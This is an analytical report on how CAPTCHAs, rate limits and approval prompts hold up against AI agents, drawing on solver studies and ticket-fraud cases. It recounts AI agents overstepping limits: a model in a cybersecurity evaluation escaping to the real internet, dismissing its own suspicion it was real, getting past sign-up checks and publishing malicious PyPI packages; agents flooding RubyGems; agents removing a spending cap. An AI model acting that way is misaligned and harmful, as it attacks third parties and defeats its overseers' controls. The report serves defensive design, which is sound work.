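At login, a website can require the key or phone that the account holder registered earlier. A new visitor has registered nothing, so at sign-up the website's operator has to judge from a single visit whether the visitor is a person. The usual tool is a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

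A CAPTCHA can protect a site for two reasons. The first is that people can solve it and software can't, which is a human ability rather than a human limit. The second is that people are slow and want to be paid, which matters because an attacker whose software fails can still hire them to solve the puzzles. These two protections weakened at different times.

### What a CAPTCHA measures

The most visible evidence that a visitor is human is the answer to the puzzle, such as which squares contain a bus. The service can also record how long the visitor took to start and how evenly the clicks are spaced. It can track the pointer, because a hand tends to move a mouse along an uneven path. And it can check the reputation of the browser and the network, for instance whether the browser carries cookies from months of ordinary use, or whether the network address has recently sent spam.

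The puzzle is the only part of these tests that visitors notice, and many now never see one. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used service, gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the site's operator decides whether a low score leads to a refusal, an extra check or nothing. According to AI Productivity's *CAPTCHAs Still Catch AI Agents, New Research Finds*, the score draws on dozens of behavioural signals. Operators like this scoring because most customers pass without doing anything and software has become good at solving the puzzles.

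The operator then has to choose a threshold. Suppose 10,000 visitors try to sign up in a day and 500 of them are automated. A threshold that catches 90% of the automated visitors and wrongly flags 2% of the people stops 450 bots and 190 people, so about three in ten of those it stops are human.

Behavioural signals may hold up better against AI agents than puzzles do. AI Productivity reports that the company Roundtable AI found existing systems can still tell agents from people by their behaviour over a whole browsing session, even when the agents recognise the pictures in a puzzle. This is a short news item about one company's work, and the solver studies below provide better evidence.

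An AI agent acting for a user produces signals that are accurate but contradictory. If it runs in the user's own browser, the cookies and network address are those of a long-standing human customer, but the clicks come from software. A single score from "bot" to "human" cannot represent a program that a customer sent.

### From a barrier to a small toll

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues proposed the CAPTCHA in 2003 as a way to use hard AI problems for security, so the protection lasts only as long as the problem stays hard. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers moved from distorted text to photographs and then to small logic games as software became able to solve each type.

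Businesses sprang up that pass CAPTCHA puzzles to low-paid workers, so attackers did not have to wait for better software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this trade in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) and argued for judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. Anon, a software vendor, says solving services charge as little as $0.001 per puzzle. At that rate, solving one puzzle for each of 10,000 fake accounts costs $10.

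*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) showed that people had little advantage left over bots. In the study, 1,400 people solved 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, whereas bots in earlier published research had reached 99.8% accuracy in under a second. The bot figures came from other researchers' experiments, so the conditions differed, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

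By the time AI agents arrived, anyone could get past a CAPTCHA by paying about a tenth of a cent. CAPTCHAs still kept out the many simple scripts whose authors did not bother to pay.

### What the solver studies found

Older bots were mostly programs built to solve one kind of puzzle. Since 2025, researchers have tested general-purpose models, which were not trained for the task.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a live browser on 225 puzzles that its team had created. The puzzles covered 20 types inspired by commercial ones, leaving out plain distorted text as too easy. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu and colleagues), by much of the same team, first tested newer models on existing puzzle types. It then presented 27 new types designed around tasks that agents did badly, such as following motion over time, carrying a count from one step to the next, or dragging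 a piece to the right spot.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. It repeated the test on cluttered pages and with harder versions, and then with a rule that accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle.

The smallest of these studies, *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026), got the most press. Fehrensen and Hubler collected puzzles from darknet sites, which are reachable only through anonymising software. In one type, the visitor must click the only ring with a gap in it. In another, the visitor must rotate a picture until it lines up with its surroundings. Pogorelec (2026) covered the work for Help Net Security in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, which gives the scores for the rotation puzzles.

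| Study | Test set | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, May 2025 | 225 puzzles, 20 types | 93.3% | 40% (OpenAI o3) |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Two existing types | No comparison | 100% on one, about 90% on the other |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | 519 puzzles, 27 new types | Near the maximum | Under 10% |
| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Ten types, clean pages | No comparison | 90% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
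| Song and colleagues, June 2026 | Eight types, with checks on the solving process | No comparison | 45% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Fehrensen and Hubler, August 2026 | 10 ring puzzles | No comparison | 100% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Pogorelec, on the same study | 10 rotation puzzles | No comparison | 70% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The first two rows suggest rapid progress in nine months, but they exaggerate it, because 40% is an average over 20 types and the later scores cover two types that the models could handle.

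The low scores on the new puzzles should be read with more caution because they partly reflect how the puzzles were chosen. Liu and colleagues tested candidate types on models first and kept those that remained difficult for agents and solvable by people. There is no particular reason to expect the scores to stay low with the next generation of models. Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure and that a robust defence has to keep the pass rate for machines near zero. How low the rate needs to be depends on whether the visitor can try again. If an agent passes 5% of the time and gets a fresh puzzle after each failure, it has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 tries, assuming the tries are independent.

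Song and colleagues provide the best evidence for shifting from checking puzzle answers to checking behaviour. On the eight puzzle types where they could check the solving process, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to about 24% when it had to pass that check as well as answer correctly. But the study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many people would fail the same checks, which ran in a simulator that does not reproduce a commercial bot-detection service. The results also depend on the agent's tools, not only its model, so the gap could close without the model becoming more intelligent.

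Each darknet result carries little weight individually because it rests on only ten puzzles. A score of seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. GPT-4o and Grok 4.20 each solved one rotation puzzle in ten, which is about what guessing among the eight possible positions would yield. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Fehrensen and Hubler used it because OpenAI's newer models no longer let them fix the setting that controls randomness. Their most useful finding is that a conventional image-processing program, without a language model, solved all ten rotation puzzles in about six thousandths of a second each. Darknet sites use puzzles alone because their visitors switch off JavaScript, the browser feature that makes tracking possible. Pogorelec points out that the sites therefore lack the behavioural signals that mainstream CAPTCHAs rely on.

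On the ring puzzle in the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting took 88 seconds and about 2,600 tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. To match the tenth of a cent that a human solver costs, those tokens would have to cost less than 40 cents per million, which is below what leading models have generally cost. For bulk fraud, hired people may still be cheaper than a general-purpose agent. But an agent can attempt a puzzle it meets in the middle of a longer job and carry on, without anyone having arranged a solver in advance.

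### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

The fullest public account of an agent working through sign-up checks comes from a test that went wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published it in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In September it published a longer assessment that revised some of the July conclusions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic did not disclose when the run took place, only that the earliest incident it found dated from April.

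Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The target company was fictional and, according to the instructions, the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in the test environment, which the evaluation firm Irregular had built, left the connection open. The model ran without the misuse safeguards in Anthropic's products because the exercise was meant to measure what it could do without them.

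The model had reached the real internet by its 30th action. Between its 60th and 69th actions, it decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get software, so that the fictional company's machines would install it. Only registered users can publish there, so the model had to open an account.

The model faced several checks in registering on PyPI. The registration page had bot protection and required an email address from a provider that PyPI had not blocked. Email providers had their own sign-up checks, including phone number requirements, and a phone number cost money. From roughly action 85 to action 300, the model tried one email provider after another. From 300 to 560, it looked for a phone number and briefly for funds to buy one, but got neither. It eventually met the email requirement without a phone number, registered on PyPI and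 published its package around action 1,400.

The model published three versions of the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that firm's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. The session timed out at action 1,881, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

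The bot protection also led the model to suspect that it was on the real internet, which the designers did not intend. At action 81 the model wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet", and at the next action that an upload to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued. Anthropic treated this in July as an arguably reasonable mistake, but was less forgiving in September. When its staff showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run. In re-runs, stronger hints that the internet was real did not change what the model did, but a flat statement that the host was on the public internet ended its attempts by that route. A sign-up check may give an agent evidence that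 it is dealing with the real world, but operators shouldn't count on that evidence to stop it.

### Why "delayed" is the accurate word

Journalists focused on the CAPTCHA in the transcript Anthropic had released, which runs to more than 1,000 pages. The data scientist Colin Fraser drew attention to the passages in which the model struggled with picture tests. The headline of Dellinger (2026), *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, is stronger than the article itself, which says that models cannot solve a CAPTCHA "efficiently". Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, agreed with an earlier report that the test had stumped the bot.

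*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from the coverage in which the model tries to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired and it had to start again.

The sign-up checks delayed the agent but did not stop it from registering an account and publishing a package. About 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions, or 70%, came after it first tried to get an email account and before it published the package. Anthropic gives a range of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work for the runs in its four incidents. If actions took similar amounts of time, the delay was about 7 to 24 hours. The CAPTCHA accounts for only part of this, since the search for email accounts and phone numbers also took hundreds of actions.

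Schneier compares the episode with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, and finds it hard to know what to believe. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different models and a successful run can include hours of failure.

A delay protects a system only if someone notices the attack or the attacker runs out of time or money during the delay. In this case nobody was watching. Anthropic found the run in a review that it began on 23 July, and PyPI's scanners could act only once there was a package to scan. The attempts were also spread over many email and phone services as well as PyPI, so no single company could see the whole sequence. A long enough delay would still stop an agent with a fixed budget. If the session's time limit had fallen at action 1,300 instead of 1,881, the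 same checks would have prevented the attack completely.

Delay is also more effective against someone who needs many accounts. A day's work is little to someone whose whole plan needs one account, but a spammer who needs 1,000 accounts has to do 1,000 days of work. Running 1,000 agents in parallel would still finish the job in a day, and only the computing bill would grow.

This was one run of one model in unusual conditions, so it does not show how often an agent would get through. In later simulations modelled on the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulations measured how readily the models would do harm, not how well they could complete sign-up forms.

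### Accounts in bulk at RubyGems

RubyGems, the equivalent registry for the Ruby programming language, faced account creation on a much larger scale. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, reconstruct the events from the public packages. On 11 and 12 May 2026, agents submitted more than 2,000 packages, an average of one every 86 seconds. They had got past the registry's email confirmation and opened many accounts. Some packages attempted to steal users' access keys through a flaw in the RubyGems server, and Kitts and colleagues don't know whether any succeeded.

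Security companies had already noticed the campaign and were puzzled by it, because many packages only fetched public information from British local government websites. Kitts and colleagues attribute the campaign to internal OpenAI agents. An AI-text detector classified the packages they submitted as entirely machine-written, which suggests that a language model wrote them but doesn't show whose model it was. Hundreds of package names contain the letters "oai", fifteen packages give "oai" as their author, and one lists a contact address beginning with "openai". The tasks also overlap with those in a separate case in which, Kitts and colleagues say, OpenAI's agents tried to edit a public wiki.

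The attribution is plausible, but it relies on labels that anyone could have typed, though someone faking them would have had little reason to do so for council data. Kitts and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's records, which could settle the question, and they acknowledge they do not know why the agents acted as they did.

RubyGems stopped all new registrations from 12 to 16 May and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The flood of packages stopped, but Kitts and colleagues count five more from the same agents in late May and 83 on 18 June. Email confirmation evidently took the agents very little effort per account. When accounts are that easy to open, limiting what each one may do also achieves little, because an agent can open another.

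### Scarce resources and tedious steps

Both incidents suggest judging every sign-up check by what a visitor would have to give up to open a ten-thousandth account. If each account uses up something limited, such as money or an existing member's goodwill, that limit applies to an agent too. A check that requires only patience fails for the same reason as the court's thirty-field request form. The Mythos 5 run included both kinds of check in a single chain. The model never obtained a phone number, which cost money it did not have, but it got through where an email address was enough.

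The table classifies common checks on this basis. Its verdicts apply to an outside agent and are based mainly on reasoning about cost, because the two incidents give direct evidence only about email, phone numbers and puzzles.

| Sign-up check | What it rests on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long form, or questions with no fee | Tedium | Fails |
| Email confirmation that accepts free addresses | Tedium | Fails |
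| Picture or text puzzle | Tedium, and a skill that models increasingly have | Weakens: delay and a small cost remain |
| Behaviour and reputation score | Partly scarce: a good history takes time to build | Weakens |
| Phone number | Scarce: numbers cost money | Holds up to the price of a number |
| Fee or refundable deposit | Scarce: money | Holds if the fee exceeds what an account is worth |
| Invitation from an existing member | Scarce: the member's standing | Holds if members lose something when a guest misbehaves |

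A sign-up check holds only if passing it costs more than the account is worth to a fraudster, whereas a long random key holds whatever the account is worth. Requiring a phone number that costs $2 protects an account worth 50 cents, but not one worth $20. The requirement also fails if the website accepts a free email address instead, because fraudsters can take the easier route, as they can with account recovery.

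These checks do little to stop a delegated agent, because its user can supply a real phone number, card and invitation. The website may want to let such agents in. Anon argues that CAPTCHAs now perversely block a customer's openly declared agent while abusers get through by paying solving services. Anon's business gives it a reason to stress lost customers, and its claim that well-behaved agents avoid solving services is a generalisation about how AI companies behave. Its complaint still identifies a real fault, since a CAPTCHA tests whether the visitor is human, while the operator usually wants to know whether someone will answer for the account.

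### What the tests cost people

Site operators can more easily see the bots a test stops than the people it turns away. The United Nations University cites a case study in which the owner of a sign-up form replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection, and the share of visitors who completed the form rose from 48% to 64%. If all the additional sign-ups were people, the CAPTCHA had been turning away one in four of those who would otherwise have joined. Some may have been bots, and this was only one form, but even a quarter of that loss would matter to most businesses.

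Puzzles that test whether a visitor is human are harder for some people than for others. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle unless the website offers an alternative, and an audio version doesn't help someone who is also hard of hearing. Visitors also need to share the puzzle designer's idea of what belongs in a category. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked in biology and genomics, reported failing the fourth level of the "I'm Not a Robot" game because its definition of a vegetable made no sense to them. Making puzzles harder in order to keep out better models also makes them harder for people, whose abilities haven't changed.

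Invisible scoring removes the puzzle but can penalise people who use computers in unusual ways. Someone who navigates by keyboard leaves no record of pointer movement, and a screen reader may jump between parts of a page much as a bot does. The scoring also needs data, and UNU lists browsing history and previously visited websites among what reCAPTCHA collects. Visitors who protect their privacy by blocking tracking or clearing cookies give the system less evidence that they are human, so they are more likely to face an extra check.

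### Proof of personhood

Some researchers would replace these guesses with a credential. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe a digital token that lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, for example by meeting them. It then puts a cryptographic credential on their phone. At sign-up, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and produces a pseudonym specific to that website. If the person signs up there again, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the operator can refuse the second account. Other websites receive different pseudonyms, so they cannot use them to link the person's accounts.

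Adler and colleagues argue that these credentials would stay scarce because AI systems cannot pass for people offline or break modern cryptography, so neither better models nor more computing power would yield more of them. Bans would also be more effective, since a banned user could not immediately open another account. Honest users could visit an issuer once instead of solving puzzles for years, and they would reveal less about themselves to websites than they do through an identity document or a tracking score.

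Critics raise several objections, some of which Adler and colleagues anticipate. People without papers or a nearby office could be shut out of much of the web. Whoever issues the credentials gains power over who may speak online, and a government could withhold or revoke them. Biometric enrolment adds another risk, because nobody can replace a leaked iris pattern. World scans irises to establish that each member is a unique person, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to temporarily stop collecting such data there. The limit of one credential per person also applies only within each issuer, so a determined person may be able to open ten accounts on a website that accepts ten issuers.

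For AI agents, the most important objection is that people can lend their credentials. A credential proves that a person enrolled, not that a person is acting now, so its owner can rent it out or give it to an agent. But if people charged a hypothetical $20 per credential, an account would cost 20,000 times as much as a solved CAPTCHA, and every ban would use up one of a limited supply of willing people. A well-run scheme would probably prevent outside agents from registering accounts in bulk. It would do much less against a plan like the one in the Mythos 5 run, which needed only one account, and it would not restrain an agent whose owner had lent it a genuine credential.

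The benefit therefore depends on what an account can do. A registry whose packages run on other people's machines has a stronger case for demanding proof that each account belongs to a different person than a discussion forum, where people may come for the anonymity. The forum's operator could instead charge a small refundable deposit, or let anyone join but limit what new accounts can do at first.

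## Limits on attempts, speed and volume

A rate limit caps how many requests or attempts a system accepts in a given time. One use is to restrict what a new account may do. Some rate limits hold against anyone because they allow too few attempts for an attack to succeed. Others are set just above what a person could plausibly do, on the assumption that honest visitors will never reach them and dishonest ones will.

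### What a rate limit counts

The designer of a rate limit chooses what to count, such as failed logins, page requests or tickets, and whether to count it per account, network address, device or payment card. The designer also sets the period the count covers and what happens when it reaches the cap. A US standard for organisations that handle sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, leaves the numbers to each organisation but lists possible responses. The system can lock the account temporarily or until an administrator releases it, delay the next attempt, or alert an administrator. Most automatic lockouts are temporary, because otherwise a stranger could lock the owner out permanently by typing wrong passwords.

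The period over which a cap counts failed attempts determines what kind of limit it is. SecureAuth's *Password Throttling configuration guide*, the manual for a commercial login product, gives the example of five attempts in five minutes. Someone who fails five times at 1 p.m. has to wait until 1.05, when the first failure drops out of the count. The cap then allows five more failures in the next five minutes, and so on. This limits the speed of attempts, but the total depends on the person's patience.

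Any unit used to count attempts or purchases will miscount some people. A cap per network address counts an office of 300 people sharing one address as a single visitor, and a cap per payment card counts someone with three cards as three customers.

### Caps that bound the odds

NIST requires a service to disable a login method on an account after 100 consecutive failed attempts with that method, and the user then has to register it again. A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, so 100 guesses have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The service must not reset the count when it sends a new code, so requesting one doesn't give the guesser more attempts.

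This calculation is the same for any guesser, whether the 100 attempts take a second or a year. With the same cap, a fast computer and a typist would each have about a 1 in 4,570 chance of guessing Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password if a machine had picked the letters at random.

An hourly cap works very differently, even when the number is the same. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, an older entry in a security checklist for web developers, allows up to 100 failed attempts per hour on an account, or 876,000 a year. If an attacker made that many guesses at a six-digit code that changed after every guess, the probability of at least one correct guess would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁸⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 58%. OWASP's entry covers password guessing and recommends several other measures alongside the cap, so the comparison is a little unfair. But it shows that an hourly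 cap relies heavily on nobody guessing continuously for a year, which ordinary scripts could do long before AI agents existed.

NIST's bound of 1 in 10,000 assumes that only one code is valid at a time. Services may accept a time-based code for somewhat longer than its normal period to allow for inaccurate clocks, so several codes can be valid at once. Accepting three codes triples the chance of a correct guess. The bound also covers only a single run of failures, because a successful login by the owner normally resets the count. To limit the chance over a whole year, a service needs a second count that successful logins don't reset.

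The cap also applies to each account separately. If thieves had the passwords to 10,000 accounts and used up the cap on each, they should expect about one success. They would also disable the login codes of nearly 10,000 people, which a help desk would almost certainly notice.

For passwords that people choose, the cap limits the number of guesses but not their quality. NIST therefore requires services to reject common passwords, and recommends a list long enough to cover what an attacker would probably try before reaching the cap. No such list can cover every password based on personal details, such as the name of a user's dog, which an agent can find with less effort than a person can. A cap of 100 tries is therefore still fully effective for random codes, but somewhat less effective for passwords with a personal meaning.

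### When the cap applies to each account

Ticket brokers used to pay people to stand in line, according to a letter to two US senators from Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation (2025). Each person could hold one place in one queue, so the broker had to pay another person for each extra place. Online, an account holds the place instead of a person.

If a seller allows four tickets per account, a broker with 1,000 accounts can buy 4,000 tickets without exceeding the limit on any account. As with sign-up checks, the cost of another account restrains the broker, who weighs it against the profit on the tickets that account can buy.

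Court papers give a rough idea of how high that cost would need to be. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Elite Events, a Georgia ticket broker. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the firm exceeded the ticket limit at 2,431 events, bought 86,869 tickets for them and made more than $3.5 million in profit. That is about $40 a ticket. Where the limit was six tickets, one more account could bring in around $240 at a single event, far more than the cost of a phone number or a solved CAPTCHA, and the firm could use the account again at the next event.

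### What happened in ticket sales

Ticket sales have tested these limits harder than almost anything else online, mostly before AI agents existed. The best-known failure came in November 2022, when Ticketmaster began selling tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. It had asked fans to register beforehand for invitation codes, and 3.5 million did. According to a company statement reported by KQED, its systems then received 3.5 billion requests, four times the previous peak, and it slowed some sales and postponed others. It also cancelled the planned sale to the general public (Claims Journal, 2025).

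The Record reports the company's breakdown of the traffic as 14 million fans and more than 3 billion bots. The second figure is almost certainly a count of requests, because it is so close to the total of about 3.5 billion. If so, software made at least 86% of the requests, and fans made at most 500 million, or about 36 each. Fans alone would then have kept traffic well below the previous peak of about 875 million requests. These figures come from the company, which had a botched sale to explain, but they suggest that the limits first failed to keep the site running, before the question of who got the tickets arose.

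Congress had already tried to back such limits with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits. The Act also forbids reselling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the circumvention, or knew or should have known about it. The FTC had enforced the Act only once before a presidential order in 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It brought two cases that year, and the Elite Events case followed.

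The first, in August 2025, was against Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland. The FTC alleges that the firm bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year, for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. That averages 5.6 per account, so checking each account separately might have found nothing wrong.

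In the same case, the firm allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four. That is an average of 5.5 per account, which would mean some accounts exceeded the limit. The later complaint against Elite Events describes an automatic check at Ticketmaster that applies the limit to a single transaction. If that was also the main check in the Springsteen sale, an account could have exceeded the posted limit by making several purchases. A reviewer can look for this mismatch by comparing the written policy with the software's settings.

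Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act did not apply because the firm used no bots. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument on 29 April and let the case proceed. The judge wrote that the Act applies to "any person" and that people working together can do the same harm as bots. On that reading, a broker gains no legal advantage by switching from hired buyers to AI agents. The opinion takes the FTC's allegations as true, as courts do at this stage, and mentions more than 13,000 accounts and just over 107,265 tickets. The ticket figure is hard to reconcile with the FTC's announcement. In June the firm lost a separate suit challenging the FTC's case, but *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that it can still raise its constitutional arguments in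 the main case.

The Elite Events case is the most useful for thinking about agents, because people did the buying. The FTC alleges in its complaint that the firm employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad, and made more than 42,000 purchases over roughly four years, or about 28 a day. The purchases must have bunched around sale dates, but a cap that blocks only buying "faster than any person" would not stop buyers who are people. An agent would replace the buyer's wage with a computing bill but would still need an account.

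The penalty is unlikely to deter other brokers. Elite Events and its owners accepted a judgment of more than $10.7 million but will pay only $300,000, because they cannot afford the rest. That is less than a tenth of the alleged profit. They are also permanently barred from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits.

The largest case is against Live Nation and Ticketmaster. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states accused them of tolerating brokers who broke the limits, and of earning fees when those brokers resold the tickets. The plaintiffs cite an internal review that found five brokers with 6,345 accounts and 246,407 tickets between them. They also allege that in 2021 Ticketmaster decided against third-party identity checks because these were "too effective". If that is right, Ticketmaster rejected a way to make extra accounts harder to get.

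Live Nation denies the charge. It says that the industry had long let a broker with several employees hold several accounts, and that fees on concert resales make up less than 2% of its revenue. It also reads the BOTS Act more narrowly than the FTC does, arguing that the Act protects technological controls and that exceeding a ticket limit is not illegal in itself. On 28 September 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, the FTC wants a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation wants one in October 2028.

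Whatever the courts decide, Live Nation has changed the rule. In October 2025 it announced that each person or company could have only one account, and that every account reselling tickets on Ticketmaster would need its own taxpayer number. Because a taxpayer number belongs to a person or a registered business, requiring one limits resellers more effectively than requiring an email address, which is free to create.

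### Counting automated visitors

Operators have little data on how much of their traffic comes from AI agents. Live Nation writes in a letter that Ticketmaster blocks more than 200 million bots a day, five times as many as in 2019. Ticketmaster also receives up to 25 million attempts a day to open accounts and blocks over 99% of them, so up to 250,000 may get through on the busiest days. These include both real customers and bots that the filter missed, but the letter does not include the number of each.

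A count of blocked bots is also hard to interpret, because it rises when more bots arrive, when the filter improves, or when blocked bots try again. Live Nation wrote the letter to answer an accusation that it ignored bots, so it had good reason to choose large numbers. The company warns that AI is making scalpers faster and harder to stop, but its counts do not separate AI agents from older bots.

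Investigators who worked backwards from single incidents, as Kitts and colleagues did at RubyGems, have separated agent traffic from other traffic more clearly. Their method gives a fairly firm number for one campaign, but not the agents' share of traffic in general. Some agents identify themselves, while others work in their users' own browsers and send much the same requests that a person would. An operator's estimate of the overall share would therefore depend heavily on how many agents identify themselves.

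Speed alone would often be a poor way to tell agents from people. For an hour, a person could match the average pace of the agents at RubyGems and in the Hugging Face intrusion, although those agents may have worked in much faster bursts.

### Errors in both directions

A limit set for people can fail to stop a harmful agent and can block a harmless one. Harmful agents get through because waiting doesn't deter them, and because the work can be split among many agents or among many accounts held by one agent. A person who hits an hourly cap may go home, while an agent may still be there in the next hour, even without intending to evade the cap.

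The second error will become more common as people give routine tasks to AI assistants. Suppose a customer changes a password and forgets to update the assistant that checks the account each morning. A person would fail three or four times and then look for the new password. A badly written assistant might repeat the old one until the service disables the login at the hundredth failure, perhaps within a minute.

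NIST chose the limit of 100 failed attempts to balance the chance of a correct guess against the number of users who would need account recovery. The chance of a correct guess is the same whether a person or an agent is guessing, but the number of users who need recovery stays low only because honest people give up long before 100 attempts. When agents make the attempts, the limit still keeps guessers out, but it may lock out more customers and send them to account recovery, which is often the weakest way into an account.

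Attitudes to automated ticket buying formed when nearly all the software doing it belonged to scalpers. Live Nation has proposed banning brokers from using any software that "runs automated tasks over the internet" to buy tickets, and argues for broad wording because it sees no downside to deterring too much bot use. The proposal covers only brokers, but an equally broad filter would also stop a fan's AI assistant that waits in the queue and buys two seats, which would hurt both the fan and the venue.

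Raising the speed limit to let assistants through would also let outside agents work at that speed, while lowering it would catch more of both. To avoid this trade-off, an operator has to limit something other than speed.

### Limits on value and effect

The maximum damage from misused accounts is about n × r × T × v, where n is the number of accounts the actor has, r is how fast each may act, T is how long the misuse lasts, and v is the harm each action does to the victim. A speed limit caps only r. In the past, T stayed small because people went home and n stayed small because accounts took effort to open, but neither is safe to assume with agents.

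Suppose a shop lets each support worker issue up to 30 refunds an hour, each for up to $50. Someone misusing one login could give away $1,500 an hour, or $12,000 in an eight-hour shift. An agent working through the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning could give away $90,000 at the same rate. If the shop instead capped its total refunds at $2,000 a day, the agent could give away at most $8,000 over those four calendar days, no matter how many accounts it used or how fast it worked.

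On busy days, honest refunds can also use up the $2,000 allowance, and customers then have to wait. Someone could also exhaust it on purpose to cause a nuisance. But the shop knows in advance the most it can lose, and can set the limit by what it can afford, without guessing how fast a person types.

Ticket sellers can also limit what buyers do with their tickets. Live Nation lets artists rule out resale for profit on its exchange, and its new policy stops brokers from listing more tickets than the purchase limit. A thousand accounts are of little use to someone who cannot sell the tickets at a markup. But Live Nation estimates that more than 80% of concert resales happen on other marketplaces, so rules about listings on Ticketmaster don't affect most resales. Restricting transfers of the ticket itself would cover more of them, but would also make it harder for fans who fall ill to give their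 tickets away.

The verdicts below follow the review procedure. The FTC's cases support the verdicts on purchase caps, and the rest depend mainly on arithmetic and reasoning.

| Limit | Outside agent | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap on guesses at a random code | Holds | Holds, though a faulty agent can lock its user out |
| Hourly or daily cap on guesses | Weakens: the total grows with patience | Weakens, and can lock the user out |
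| Request cap set just above human speed | Weakens: it still protects the site from overload | Weakens: it may stop honest work and allow slow misuse |
| Purchase cap per account | Holds up to the cost of another account | Holds if the user has one account |
| Cap on total value across all accounts | Holds if the agent cannot raise it | Holds on the same condition |

The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. In Breckenridge and colleagues' study, some agents removed a wallet spending cap, which is a limit on value. Whoever sets a value cap should keep the means of changing it out of the agent's reach.

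Caps on value also do little where a single action can cause the harm. The Mythos 5 run published less than most registries would consider limiting. Similarly, a cap would have to be set at zero to stop an agent from sending one confidential file to the wrong address or deleting one database, which wouldn't be sensible. For actions like these, organisations usually want a person to review each request before it takes effect.

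## Approval queues and permission prompts

Organisations use approval queues to hold risky actions until a person accepts or rejects them. A permission prompt does this for a single action. The software stops, shows the user what it is about to do and waits for an answer. Banks and software teams relied on such checks long before AI agents existed. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, because they show permission prompts often and their makers record the answers.

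### What an approval adds and what it needs

An approval can add a second judgement from someone who did not propose the action. It also adds a pause, during which the proposer may reconsider, and a record of who agreed to what. A manager who approves forty purchase orders at the end of the day without opening them still supplies the pause and the record, but not the second judgement. An auditor who looks only at the record will find nothing wrong.

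For the second judgement, the requests have to be few enough to read, and each has to contain enough information to tell a good action from a bad one. The reviewer also needs time to think and has to be free to refuse. A reviewer can lose that freedom even if nobody forbids refusing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything.

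The answer to a permission prompt also has to come from the right person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) reports that agents sometimes accepted confirmation from someone other than their owner.

### The arithmetic of a queue

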